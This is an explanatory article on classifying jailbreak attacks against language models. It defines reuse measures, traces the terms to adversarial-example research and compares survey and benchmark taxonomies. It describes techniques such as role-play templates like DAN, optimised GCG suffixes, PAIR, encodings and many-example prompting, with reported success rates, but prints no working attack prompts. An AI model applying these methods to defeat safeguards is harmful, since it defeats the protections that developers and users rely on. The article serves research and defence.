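# Classifying jailbreak attacks as instance-specific or transferable

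## What makes a jailbreak reusable

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks are text typed into a chatbot, but images and audio can also be used. Some circulate on forums such as Reddit, and others come from security researchers who attack a model so they can report the weakness to its developer. The request is the forbidden task itself, without anything the attacker adds to get it past the safeguards.

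Researchers commonly sort jailbreaks into hand-made edits that work once and automated or general methods that an attacker can use again. An instance-specific jailbreak works for one request, or for one request on one model, and nobody expects it to work beyond that. A reusable one carries over to other requests, other models or both. This difference matters because once someone publishes a reusable jailbreak, people who could never have devised it can use it, while a single-use jailbreak gives its finder only one forbidden answer.

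Definitions of "jailbreak" differ on whether an attack must succeed to count. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, define a jailbreak by the attacker's aim, as malicious text meant to make a model depart from its developer's intent. Under that definition, a failed attempt counts, and so does a prank such as getting a translation program to translate into the wrong language. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term more narrowly in its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards". The narrower sense fits the question of reuse better, since a jailbreak has to work once before anyone can ask whether it works again.

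### The safeguards it meets

A language model learns from vast amounts of internet text, much of it objectionable, so developers train it further to decline certain requests. This refusal training changes the model itself, so a public chatbot will normally refuse a user who asks directly for something forbidden.

Safety classifiers are separate models, usually smaller than the one they protect, that screen inputs or outputs and block those they find harmful. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that watch for dangerous cybersecurity work during a conversation. When one of them blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead. Anthropic trains these classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign, and has them block some requests that are probably harmless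 as a safety margin. Screening can also run in stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes any suspicious exchange to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation.

Developers also look for patterns of misuse after the fact. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this combination of safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring "defence-in-depth". Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the usual picture of Swiss cheese slices, where one layer covers the holes in another.

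Because safeguards are layered, a text that defeats a model's refusal training may still fail against the classifier in front of the same model. The claim that a jailbreak "works on model X" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which safeguards were running and on what date. Some safeguards change quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier over several weeks while the model was already in public use.

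### Four things that go by one name

People use the word "jailbreak" for at least four different things, and each of them is reusable in its own way.

An *artefact* is the finished text or other input that the attacker sends to the model. A *template* is an artefact with a slot for different requests. A *technique* is the general idea behind an attack, such as role-play or encoding, and many artefacts can share it. A *pipeline* is an automated procedure that produces artefacts, often a new one for each request.

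*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains an artefact, a template, a technique and a pipeline. The pipeline is an optimiser that searches for a string of characters to append to a request so that the model complies where it would otherwise refuse. A string it finds is an artefact when joined to a particular request, and a template when the request is left blank. Appending an optimised suffix is the technique, which Rao and colleagues classify as a "lexical" attack, meaning one that depends on specific words or phrases.

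The meaning of a claim of reuse depends on which of these four it refers to. Techniques are reusable almost by definition, because anyone can write a new role-play text after the developer has blocked the old one. Calling role-play "universal" is therefore a weaker claim than calling one fixed text universal, which a test can refute. Even careful writers mix these levels. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as techniques, but later on the same page describes a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

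Techniques are also a poor basis for sorting jailbreaks. Rao and colleagues treat the technique and the intended harm as independent dimensions, because one technique can serve many harms and many techniques can lead to the same harm. A single attack also often combines several techniques. They used templates to produce a data set of 3,700 jailbreak prompts for four tasks, so the count is much smaller if templates or techniques are counted instead of prompts.

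### How it was made, and how far it goes

The usual division conflates two separate questions: whether the attacker made the jailbreak by hand or automatically, and how far someone can reuse it.

Whether a jailbreak can be reused need not depend on whether it was made by hand or automatically. Zou and colleagues linked the two in 2023, when they contrasted their automatic, general optimiser with existing jailbreaks, which they said took "significant human ingenuity" and were "brittle in practice". That was a fair description of the field at the time. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead classifies attacks by reuse alone, separating "instance-specific jailbreaks" from universal triggers that act as "master keys" for any request. Its universal attacks include a family of transformations that make harmful inputs look unfamiliar to the model, without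 using an optimised trigger.

Reuse itself has several directions, and a jailbreak can go far in one and nowhere in another.

The most familiar kind of reuse is across requests, where the same template gets answers to many forbidden tasks. Reuse across harm domains is harder. Fable 5 has separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and there is no particular reason to expect a text that evades the first set to evade the second, so a jailbreak could be universal within one domain but fail in another.

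Reuse across models means that an attack made for one model succeeds on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses "transfer attack" for the deliberate form, in which an attacker optimises an attack against models they can access, then uses it on a target model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) relates successful transfer to the jailbreak's strength on its original model and to how similarly the two models represent inputs internally. Because success depends on the models as well as the text, "transferable" strictly describes an attack together with a set of models.

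Whether a jailbreak keeps working over time is the easiest aspect of reuse to leave out of a classification. After a way around Fable 5's safeguards was reported in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The model kept its name, even though what had worked before the update mostly stopped working. One can treat this as a special case of reuse across models by counting the updated system as a different model. An advantage of this approach is that anyone reporting a result must give a date.

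### Three measures

Two of these directions have standard names: universality is reuse across requests, and transferability is reuse across models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, follows Zou and colleagues in using the terms this way. Simple fractions can express both, and pipelines need a third fraction.

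The **universality** of an artefact or template *a* on a model *M* is the share of requests, within a stated set, on which it succeeds:

U(a, M) = requests on which *a* succeeds ÷ requests tried

The **transferability** of *a* is the share of other models on which its universality reaches a stated threshold *t*:

T(a) = other models with U ≥ *t* ÷ other models tried

The **coverage** of a pipeline *P* is the share of requests for which it finds at least one working artefact within a budget *b*, such as a number of attempts or an amount of computing time:

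C(P, M, b) = requests for which *P* finds a working artefact within *b* ÷ requests tried

Each fraction depends on the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. A judge that requires usable content will produce lower fractions than one that counts anything short of a refusal as a success. Each fraction also depends on the set of requests, and a set full of mild requests will make any attack look more effective.

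Measured transferability depends on the threshold in the second formula. Suppose a template succeeds on 7, 6, 3 and 0 out of 10 requests on four models it was not designed for. With a threshold of one half, two of the four models pass and the transferability is 0.5. Raising the threshold to 70% lowers the transferability to 0.25 for the same responses. For an instance-specific artefact, the sensible set of requests is the single request it was made for. Its universality on each model is then either 0 or 1, and its transferability is the share of other models on which it succeeds.

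Published definitions of transfer vary. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no result for one prompt and one pair of models, given a success criterion fixed in advance. Another common measure is the share of artefacts made for one model that also work on a second. On its own, "60% transferred" may therefore refer to artefacts, requests or models, and the reader has to find out which.

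Universality and coverage are easy to confuse because reports tend to give both as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The two numbers are the same for a single template, which gives the attacker one attempt, but they differ once the attacker may try something else after a failure. Zou and colleagues reported both for GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, using 388 requests. Their best short suffix succeeded on 47.4% of the requests, and a longer suffix made by joining three short ones succeeded on 79.6%. Coverage, which counted a request as broken if any of the four suffixes worked, was 86.6%, higher than any single text in the experiment achieved. Repeated sampling also raises the success rate. For PaLM-2, a Google model whose answers varied from run to run, the same researchers checked eight responses and counted a success if any complied.

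### A worked example

Suppose we test two attacks on one model with the same ten forbidden requests. For the first, a person writes a role-play template by hand, inserts each request into it, and gets a forbidden answer to 8 of the 10. For the second, a pipeline works on the requests one at a time. It finds a working artefact for 9 of them within its budget, but each artefact works only for its own request.

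The pipeline has a higher attack success rate than the template (90% against 80%), but each of its artefacts has a universality of only 0.1, against 0.8 for the template. The table classifies both attacks by how each is produced and whether it can be reused across requests, with two more invented attacks in the remaining cells.

| | Works for one request | Works for many requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Made by hand** | A tester rewords one refused request until the model answers; the wording helps with none of the others. Universality 0.1. | The role-play template succeeds on 8 of 10 requests. Universality 0.8. |
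| **Made automatically** | The pipeline finds a separate artefact for 9 of 10 requests. Universality of each artefact 0.1; coverage of the pipeline 0.9. | An optimiser works on several requests at once and returns one suffix, which succeeds on 7 of 10. Universality 0.7. |

The usual two-way division fits the top-left and bottom-right cells well but the other two badly. Classifying jailbreaks by how they are produced would group the role-play template with the single-use edits, even though anyone can paste a new request into it. It would also label the pipeline's output reusable, even though each text can be used for only one request.

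The reusable part of the pipeline is its procedure. For an eleventh request, the template's owner can paste it in, but the pipeline's owner has to run the search again. A developer who blocks the template stops eight attacks at once, while one who blocks a pipeline artefact stops only one, and the pipeline can search for a replacement. Rerunning the pipeline against a second model doesn't test transferability, because no artefact is carried over from the first model.

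All four cells contain real attacks. The role-play prompt known as DAN, which Rao and colleagues trace to Reddit in 2022, was written by hand and spread widely enough that variants appeared. A single program can produce attacks in both automatic cells. Zou and colleagues first ran their optimiser separately for each of 100 requests, and it found a working suffix for 99 of them on Vicuna-7B and 56 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models from 2023. For each model, they then searched for one suffix that would work on 25 requests together, and tested it on the same model with 100 requests not used in the search. The Vicuna suffix succeeded on 98% of these requests and the Llama-2 suffix on 84%. On Llama-2, the reusable suffix did considerably better than the suffixes optimised for single requests, so an attacker does not always have to accept a lower success rate to get a reusable attack.

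The same work supplies an example for the top-left cell, though it doesn't fit neatly. One of the researchers took the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and reworded the human-readable part of each prompt, with a limit of 30 seconds per request. Close to 100% of these requests then succeeded. The researcher reworded each prompt by hand for a single request, but the prompts' suffixes came from an optimiser, so even "by hand or automatically" is sometimes a matter of degree. The third formula can apply to a person's procedure as well as a machine's, so this success rate is the researcher's coverage of the leftover requests under that time limit.

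### Where "universal" and "transferable" come from

The terms "transferable" and "universal" come from earlier research on image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too small for people to notice could make a network misread a picture. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They computed each alteration for one picture and one network, but many of the altered pictures also misled other networks, including some trained on different data. In their tests on handwritten digits, pictures altered to defeat one network produced error rates on another of 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair of networks. The alterations were instance-specific rather than universal because each was made for a single picture, even though many transferred to other networks.

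In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) defined transferability as the property that some samples produced to mislead one model also mislead others, even models of a very different design. They measured it as the proportion of samples made against one model that a second model also misclassified.

"Universal" in the present sense arrived the same year. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small alteration that would work on nearly any picture. Formally, they wanted a pattern *v*, below a fixed size, such that a classifier *k* changes its label for a picture *x* with high probability:

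P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the share of pictures on which the pattern may fail. The fooling ratio, the share of pictures whose label changes, has the same form as the universality of a jailbreak. On one network, VGG-F, a single pattern changed the label of 93.7% of 50,000 pictures that were not used to make it. The jailbreak measure is harder to define because the tester has to choose the judge and the requests. Image researchers needed no judge, since a label either changes or does not, and they had a large standard collection of pictures to sample from.

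Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied the idea of universal attacks to text. They found short strings that push a language model towards a chosen output whatever the surrounding input. They explained that such strings should worry defenders because they are easy to share and anyone can use them without access to the target model's internals. Four years later, Zou and colleagues put the words "universal" and "transferable" in their title and applied both ideas to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests.

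"Universal" and "transferable" have never been fully distinct terms. Szegedy and colleagues called their examples "somewhat universal" because they carried over to other networks, a property now called transferability. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote of "cross-model universality" and called their patterns "doubly universal". A decade later, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* still uses "cross-target transferability" for what it elsewhere calls universality. The vocabulary has also spread beyond research papers. In June 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted Anthropic's description of the attack on Fable 5 as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and wondered whether the company had ever dealt with the class of attacks in the 2023 paper.

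## How published surveys divide the attacks

Researchers who survey jailbreaks rarely sort them by whether they can be reused. Some sort by how an attacker produces the attack and some by the weakness it exploits in the model, while the most recent surveys give each attack several labels. Researchers mostly either make an assumption about reuse for a whole category or treat it as something to measure after sorting.

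### Sorting by production

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attack and defense techniques in large language models*, make the clearest distinction between manual and automatic attacks. In a manual jailbreak, a person writes a template, studies the model's answers and tries again. An automatic jailbreak runs and improves itself without human intervention. They describe manual attacks as labour-intensive and limited in scope, which is close to the common belief that a manual jailbreak works only once.

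Their own examples don't fit that description. They discuss two manual attacks in detail: DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction, and Analysis-Based Jailbreak (ABJ), which presents it as a task of analysing data. Both rely on generic templates that take any request. Liao and colleagues even write ABJ as an optimisation problem:

S* = the strategy S that maximises M_eval( LLM_target( S(X) ) )

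Here X is the forbidden request, S is a strategy for rewriting it, and M_eval is a judge that scores how harmful the target model's answer is. ABJ counts as manual only because people did the searching; the formula would describe an automatic attack just as well.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, use a finer division. Their work, later published under the name JailbreakRadar, sorts 17 attacks by two questions: whether the attack alters the forbidden request, and if so, how it produces the altered prompt. One attack leaves the request alone and changes only the settings with which the model generates text, so they call it parameter-based. The other 16 fall into five categories:

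- **Human-based** (3 attacks): prompts that people wrote and posted online.
- **Obfuscation-based** (4): encodings, translations into languages with little safety training, and requests split into fragments.
- **Heuristic-based** (3): programs that start from an existing jailbreak and vary it by mutation or random search.
- **Feedback-based** (4): programs that revise a prompt in a targeted way, using the model's gradients or a judge's scores.
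- **Fine-tuning-based** (2): models that the attacker has trained to write or rewrite jailbreaks.

Attacks in the human-based category are hand-crafted, and those in the last three categories are automated. Obfuscation attacks are partly both, because a person has to think of an encoding but a program can then apply it to any request.

Chu and colleagues filled the human-based category with the three prompt sets that had the most votes on a public jailbreak website, so it consists entirely of templates that people were already sharing and excludes rewordings that worked once for one person. They measured transferability as one of several tests after sorting the attacks, and did not use it to define a category. They offer the scheme as a way to find what attacks of one kind have in common, and as a benchmark for other researchers.

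*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on this scheme and now covers work up to 2026. Its six families are human-crafted semantic attacks, optimisation-based attacks, model-exploiting attacks, cross-modal and cross-lingual attacks, autonomous agent-driven attacks, and reasoning-exploiting attacks. Only the human-crafted, optimisation-based and agent-driven families are ways of generating an attack, although the review presents all six that way. Cross-modal and cross-lingual attacks are defined by the channel through which they arrive. Reasoning-exploiting attacks are defined by their target, the intermediate steps that some models write before answering, and model-exploiting attacks tamper with the model or its decoding. A request that someone translates by hand therefore fits both the human-crafted and the cross-lingual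 families.

Peng and colleagues treat reusability as a property of whole families of attacks. They describe human-crafted attacks as accessible to anyone but hard to scale, and optimisation-based attacks as highly automated and able to transfer between models. Writing new prompts by hand is hard to scale, but copying an existing one takes seconds. They intend the scheme to prepare for their discussion of defences and to capture what they see as a shift in 2025 and 2026 towards AI systems that attack other AI systems.

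### Sorting by what the attack exploits

Rao and colleagues (2023) found earlier classifications ad hoc and based theirs on linguistics. They distinguish five levels, including the lexical level mentioned earlier. Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding, and morpho-syntactic ones exploit sentence structure, for example by giving the model an unfinished sentence to complete. Semantic techniques rely on the meaning of instructions or examples, and pragmatic ones rely on context, as in role-play or persuasion.

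This scheme classifies attacks by what their text does, regardless of whether they are hand-crafted or automated and whether they can be reused. The role-play prompt DAN is pragmatic, and the optimised suffix is lexical. An attack can still fit more than one category. When Rao and colleagues re-sorted an earlier list of techniques, they put poems and imposed writing styles under both orthographic and pragmatic.

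Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, look behind the text to gaps in the model's training. They locate three weaknesses in how the alignment examples, which teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, relate to the much larger body of text it learned from first:

- **Mismatched generalisation**: the model learned something from that text that the alignment examples never covered, such as a rare language or a cipher.
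- **Competing objectives**: the request falls where "helpful" and "harmful" overlap, and the model puts helpfulness first.
- **Adversarial robustness**: the alignment examples cover a harmful region too thinly, so small changes to the input can tip the model into answering.

A fourth class, "mixed", takes attacks that combine techniques from at least two of the others.

Within the competing objectives category, they divide text attacks into human-crafted, in-context and automatic ones. They define human-crafted attacks as templates with placeholders for the request, so these attacks are reusable by definition. They note, however, that a request inserted mechanically may not fit the grammar around it, and the model may then misread the whole prompt.

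The scheme by Peláez-González and colleagues is meant to help developers choose countermeasures. It groups attacks on robustness by the access the attacker needs, whether the attack mutates the request or adds new text, and whether the result is readable. The researchers also record whether the attacker searched with gradients or another algorithm, but they do not group attacks this way because defences against a specific search algorithm are harder to build.

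Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, give the longest argument for sorting attacks by weakness. They first compare how earlier surveys sort them. Some, including Chu and colleagues, sort by how attackers generate attacks and how far they automate the work. Others sort by the strategy of the prompt. One of these studies grouped 78 jailbreaks into pretending, shifting attention and escalating privilege, and another drew 29 techniques from more than 600,000 contest prompts. Still others sort by the type of model under attack, or by how attacks can be composed from parts. Zhou and colleagues object that all of these schemes describe how an attack proceeds but hardly explain why it works, which leaves defenders reacting to each new method.

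Their own technical taxonomy groups attacks by four weaknesses in models. *Out-of-distribution* attacks use inputs unlike most of the training data. *Implicit pattern* attacks play on human habits that the model learned from text, such as going along with a role or deferring to authority. *Attention dilution* attacks bury the harmful part in a long or distracting context. *Prefix dependency* attacks exploit a model's tendency to keep complying once it has started.

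A separate operational taxonomy classifies attacks by how many rounds of queries they take, whether their text reads naturally, what access they need, and whether another language model writes or judges the prompts. Automation therefore appears only as a practical detail. Reuse has no category either, though Zhou and colleagues discuss "sustainability", meaning whether an attack will keep working as defences improve. They predict sustainability from the operational labels without measuring it. For instance, they expect attacks that need one query to be harder to catch by counting queries.

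Reuse still affects some of their labels. Their 43 methods include two entries for AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreak prompts. The original version needs a model's internals and many rounds of queries, so they label it white-box for prefix dependency and iterative for interaction. The version that reuses its finished prompts on other models needs neither, so they label it black-box and one-shot. Similarly, they classify AdvPrompter, a trained prompt-writer, as a learned attack when it has one attempt, and as both learned and search-based when it has ten.

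### Several labels for each attack

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 studies. They use three linked taxonomies, for attacks, defences and model vulnerabilities, and give each attack every label that applies instead of placing it in a single category.

Their taxonomy first divides attacks by the attacker's access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker can also use its weights and gradients. Within each branch, they label attacks by mechanism. GCG, the suffix optimiser of Zou and colleagues, gets two white-box labels, suffix manipulation and gradient-based optimisation. PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts against another and revises them after each failure, gets two black-box labels, one for attacks that a language model generates and one for collaboration between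 several models. They label vulnerabilities separately, giving GCG one label and PAIR two.

This scheme has no single division between hand-crafted and automated attacks. Its black-box branch has separate headings for modified prompts, automated search and attacks that use a language model as an assistant, and a method can fall under more than one. Hong and colleagues tested only methods they call universal, meaning that the logic applies across many target models, and left out techniques specific to one model. "Universal" here describes a pipeline or a technique, so PAIR qualifies even though it writes a new artefact for each request. Hong and colleagues want the labels to help readers interpret measurements, and they warn against using them to rank attacks.

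### Five attacks in six schemes

The table classifies five kinds of attack under six of these schemes. The role-play template is one that circulates online, such as DAN. The suffix comes from an optimiser such as GCG, and the attack written by another model is PAIR or a closely related method. In repeated random variation, a program submits versions of a request with small random changes until one succeeds. Many-example prompting fills the input with sample exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. "Inferred" marks a placement that follows from a scheme's definitions but isn't stated explicitly.

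| Scheme | Circulated role-play template | Optimised suffix | Attack written by another model | Repeated random variation | Many-example prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Human-based | Feedback-based | Feedback-based | Heuristic-based (inferred) | Human-based (inferred) |
| Peng and colleagues | Human-crafted | Optimisation-based | Optimisation-based or agent-driven | Optimisation-based (inferred) | Human-crafted |
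| Rao and colleagues | Pragmatic | Lexical | Pragmatic (inferred) | Orthographic (inferred) | Semantic |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Competing objectives | Adversarial robustness | Competing objectives or adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness (inferred) | Competing objectives |
| Hong and colleagues (attack labels) | Behaviour vulnerabilities | Suffix manipulation; gradient-based optimisation | Model-generated; multi-agent | Heuristic algorithms (inferred) | Behaviour vulnerabilities |
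| Zhou and colleagues | Implicit pattern; attention dilution (inferred) | Implicit pattern; prefix dependency | Implicit pattern; attention dilution | Out-of-distribution (inferred) | Out-of-distribution; implicit pattern; attention dilution |

Repeated random variation fits poorly into almost all of the surveys' categories. Chu and colleagues describe heuristic attacks as needing an existing jailbreak to start from, and Hong and colleagues describe theirs as guided by a score, but random variation needs neither.

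The surveys are least consistent about attacks written by another model. Peng and colleagues group PAIR with the optimisers, but their agent-driven family includes reasoning models that persuade other models to drop their safeguards. The difference seems to be how much of the strategy people leave to the attacking model. Peláez-González and colleagues also split these attacks. Under competing objectives, they list a system in which an attacker model writes prompts until one works or it reaches a limit. They put TAP under adversarial robustness, though Chu and colleagues describe it as sharing PAIR's mechanism, with an added step to discard weak candidates.

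None of these labels indicates how far an attack can be reused. In every row, a suffix optimised for a single request falls in the same category as one that works on many requests.

### Production or mechanism?

Sorting attacks by how they are produced is useful because it shows a developer who could mount them. GCG needs a model's weights and enough computing power to run its search. PAIR needs a second language model and ordinary access to the target, and a circulated template needs only a browser. Liao and colleagues make a related point about labour, noting that an automatic attack can run unattended.

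Classifying attacks by how they are produced reflects the effort of creating an attack, but most users of a reusable attack don't create it themselves. Hong and colleagues logged the calls that each of 20 attacks made per request. On five small open models, CodeChameleon, a fixed method that disguises requests as code, made one call and succeeded on 46.2% of requests, while GCG made 16.4 calls and succeeded on 8.2%. Other settings would change these figures, and GCG was built to find reusable suffixes, so running a new search for each request doesn't take advantage of its design. But the comparison shows how little work CodeChameleon requires of its users, because its inventors did the hard part in advance.

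Dividing attacks by the skill they require has the same problem. Hong and colleagues released their attacks on a platform with a uniform interface, so people no longer need to know how to write an optimiser to run one.

Those who prefer to sort attacks by mechanism argue that a defender has to fix the weakness whether a person or a program found it. The argument is convincing where the weakness is easy to isolate. Some attacks work only because the attacker can change how the model picks its next word or write the opening of its answer. As Peláez-González and colleagues point out, a company that serves its model over the internet can prevent these attacks by not offering those controls.

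Zhou and colleagues extend this reasoning by matching each weakness to a defence. For out-of-distribution attacks, they recommend alignment training in more languages and domains, and for implicit patterns, training on examples of role-play and appeals to authority. For attention dilution, they recommend splitting up long inputs, and for prefix dependency, adding checks during and after generation. They didn't test these recommendations. They also acknowledge that when an attack uses several weaknesses, nobody has a principled way to measure how much each contributes to its success.

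A more basic difficulty is that researchers who sort attacks by mechanism disagree about what the mechanism is, and their explanations suggest different fixes. Peláez-González and colleagues say that GCG, a well-known attack, exploits a lack of robustness. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to implicit patterns and prefix dependency, although a string of nonsense characters does not look much like a human habit. Hong and colleagues say it targets "conditional compliance", meaning that the model gives unsafe output only under particular conditions.

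The experiments of Hong and colleagues partly test whether a shared vulnerability label predicts the effect of a defence. GCG has the same single vulnerability label as GPTFuzzer, a program that mutates jailbreak templates. On the small open models, a defence that adds an optimised safety prompt cut GPTFuzzer's success rate by 36.2 percentage points. With the same defence, harmful answers under GCG increased by at least 14.6 points. Some of that increase probably comes from the defence itself, which also made models answer plain harmful requests they had previously refused. The defence's measured effect also varied with the judge. Even so, a developer who relied on the shared label would have expected the defence to affect both attacks similarly. Hong and colleagues warn that their labels don't establish causes.

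Labels for the attack procedure predict success no better. TAP has both of GPTFuzzer's attack labels and one more, but on these models, with no defence, TAP succeeded on 32.2% of requests and GPTFuzzer on 84.6%. Averages over larger groups are also sensitive to single attacks. On commercial models, attacks that transform the prompt led by an average of 2.3 points, but they trailed by 1.7 when CodeChameleon was excluded.

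Knowing how an attack is produced can also help defenders, which blurs the line between schemes for studying attackers and schemes for designing defences. Peng and colleagues note that optimised suffixes tend to be improbable text, so a filter that measures how predictable the input is can flag them. Chu and colleagues found that light defence models stopped heuristic attacks completely, because prompts developed from the same seeds resemble one another.

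The better scheme therefore depends on which safeguard a developer is repairing. Someone building a safety classifier has to recognise attacks from their text, which carries traces of how attackers produced it. To retrain the model, developers need to know which weakness to train against, even if the current names for weaknesses are imprecise.

### Hybrids

A hybrid attack combines steps by people and steps by machines. In GPTFuzzer, for example, people write jailbreak templates, and the program has a language model reword them and uses a judge to identify which new versions work. This attack would count as human if classified by its first step and automatic if classified by its last. Classifying it by the amount of work would require a way to compare human effort with computation.

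Chu and colleagues call GPTFuzzer heuristic-based, but they also record in a separate column whether each method needs an existing jailbreak as a seed, which suggests that one axis isn't enough. Automated attacks usually produce single-use prompts, but GPTFuzzer can turn one reusable template into others.

An attack's category can be a poor description of the prompt actually tested, as with MasterKey. Chu and colleagues classify it as fine-tuning-based because it uses a language model, fine-tuned on successful jailbreaks, to rewrite human-made prompts. They couldn't get its source code, so they instead used the best template from the MasterKey paper to rewrite one of their human-based prompts, AIM, which was popular on a website.

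Researchers also disagree about how to classify a single hybrid attack, ABJ. Liao and colleagues call it manual, but in Hong and colleagues' tests an assistant model wrote part of each prompt, over as many as five rounds. Against one target, Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded 27% of the time when the target served as its own assistant and 61% when the assistant was Vicuna-13B, an older model that never refused to help. All these versions are called ABJ, and none is purely manual.

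Surveys disagree about many-example prompting for a similar reason. Peláez-González and colleagues do not call it automatic, because someone has to supply the examples and write the template that holds them, though they note that an unaligned model can produce the examples. Zhou and colleagues list a language model as the generator. A later variant adds an automated search. Hong and colleagues ran it with eight examples and 128 search steps, and they group it with GCG as suffix manipulation in their attack taxonomy. They connect it with prompting by example only in their vulnerability taxonomy.

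A model can also begin an attack that a person finishes. Peláez-González and colleagues describe an attack in which a model looks for weaknesses in a leaked system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot) and a person then improves the result by hand. Peng and colleagues describe "investigator agents", trained by trial and error, whose attacks rely on readable strategies like those people use. Someone who saw only the text of these attacks might well classify them as human-crafted.

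A single axis fails on these cases because it allows only one label for a process with several steps. Surveys have handled this in different ways. A "mixed" class keeps the other categories clean but doesn't record which mechanisms an attack combines. Classifying each attack by its dominant mechanism gives it a single category but requires judging which mechanism dominates. Multiple labels preserve the most information, but the shares of the categories then add up to more than 100%.

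A weakness's share of attacks can change considerably depending on whether only primary labels are counted or all of them. In Zhou and colleagues' table, 31 of the 43 entries have more than one of the four weaknesses, and two have all four. Implicit patterns are the primary weakness in 20 entries (47%) but are listed in 34 (79%). Zhou and colleagues included only published methods with a clear attack procedure and quantitative tests, so neither count would include a prompt that only circulates on a forum.

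## How benchmarks assign each attack a label

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers run on many AI systems to compare the results. Its categories determine which attacks the testers run and how much each kind of attack counts towards a model's score. A doubtful category therefore matters more in a benchmark than in a survey, where it has little effect because readers can look at the attack's description and disagree.

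The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that publishes tests for AI systems, has gone through three versions. Version 0.5 (October 2025) used 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm to test 39 text models. Its attack families had descriptive names, such as role-playing, misdirection, encoding and cross-language attacks. The main result was the *resilience gap*, the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers under attack. A model that normally answers safely 80% of the time, but only 60% under attack, has a gap of 20 percentage points.

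This number depends on both the model and the mix of attacks. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that well-known attack styles such as role-play dominate informal collections and crowd out less visible ones. A better score may therefore mean only that the testers used different attacks.

### A tree with 17 leaves

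The MLCommons (2026) paper is version 0.7 of the benchmark, dated February 2026. It ranks no models, and MLCommons presented it as groundwork for later tests. It classifies single-turn attacks, which fit in one message, and sets rules that should let different organisations build comparable test sets.

Maple and colleagues built the classification as a tree, with every branch based on how the attacker changes a single prompt to get the model to break its rules. They searched academic databases and public lists of attacks for work from 2015 to 2025, drafted a tree, and tried to place every attack they had found. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, they first tightened the definitions, and changed the tree only if that failed. They repeated this until a full round changed nothing and every attack had exactly one leaf.

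The finished tree has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves.

| Family | How the attack works | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or spelling of the request but keeps its meaning | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations |
| Encoding abuse | Hides the request in a code or a rigid format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or play a part | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
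| Composition and ordering | Relies on how the parts of the prompt are arranged | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

Each split in the tree must use a single criterion, and each instance must go to exactly one leaf. Maple and colleagues argue that an attack with two labels would inflate the benchmark's apparent coverage and make its statistics hard to reproduce. They list six such requirements and check eight earlier frameworks against them, including those of Hong and colleagues and Peláez-González and colleagues. None of the eight meets more than three, while their own tree meets all six. This is unsurprising because they wrote the requirements for a benchmark, and most of the earlier frameworks had other purposes.

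What counts as an "instance" is less clear. Maple and colleagues write that every prompt maps to one leaf, but by their definition the tree sorts reusable classes of attack, which are closer to templates or techniques than to finished artefacts. A one-off prompt enters the tree only as an example of a recurring pattern. The tree also includes a prevalence figure for each mechanism, which is its share of the evidence they collected, much of it research papers. This measures how often a mechanism is documented, which may differ from how often attackers use it.

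When a prompt combines several tricks, the annotator chooses the leaf that matches the dominant one. If no trick clearly dominates, the prompt gets no leaf, and Maple and colleagues leave such prompts to a future version of the tree. Excluding these hardest cases makes the one-leaf rule look tidier than it otherwise would.

### Hand-made and reusable attacks in the tree

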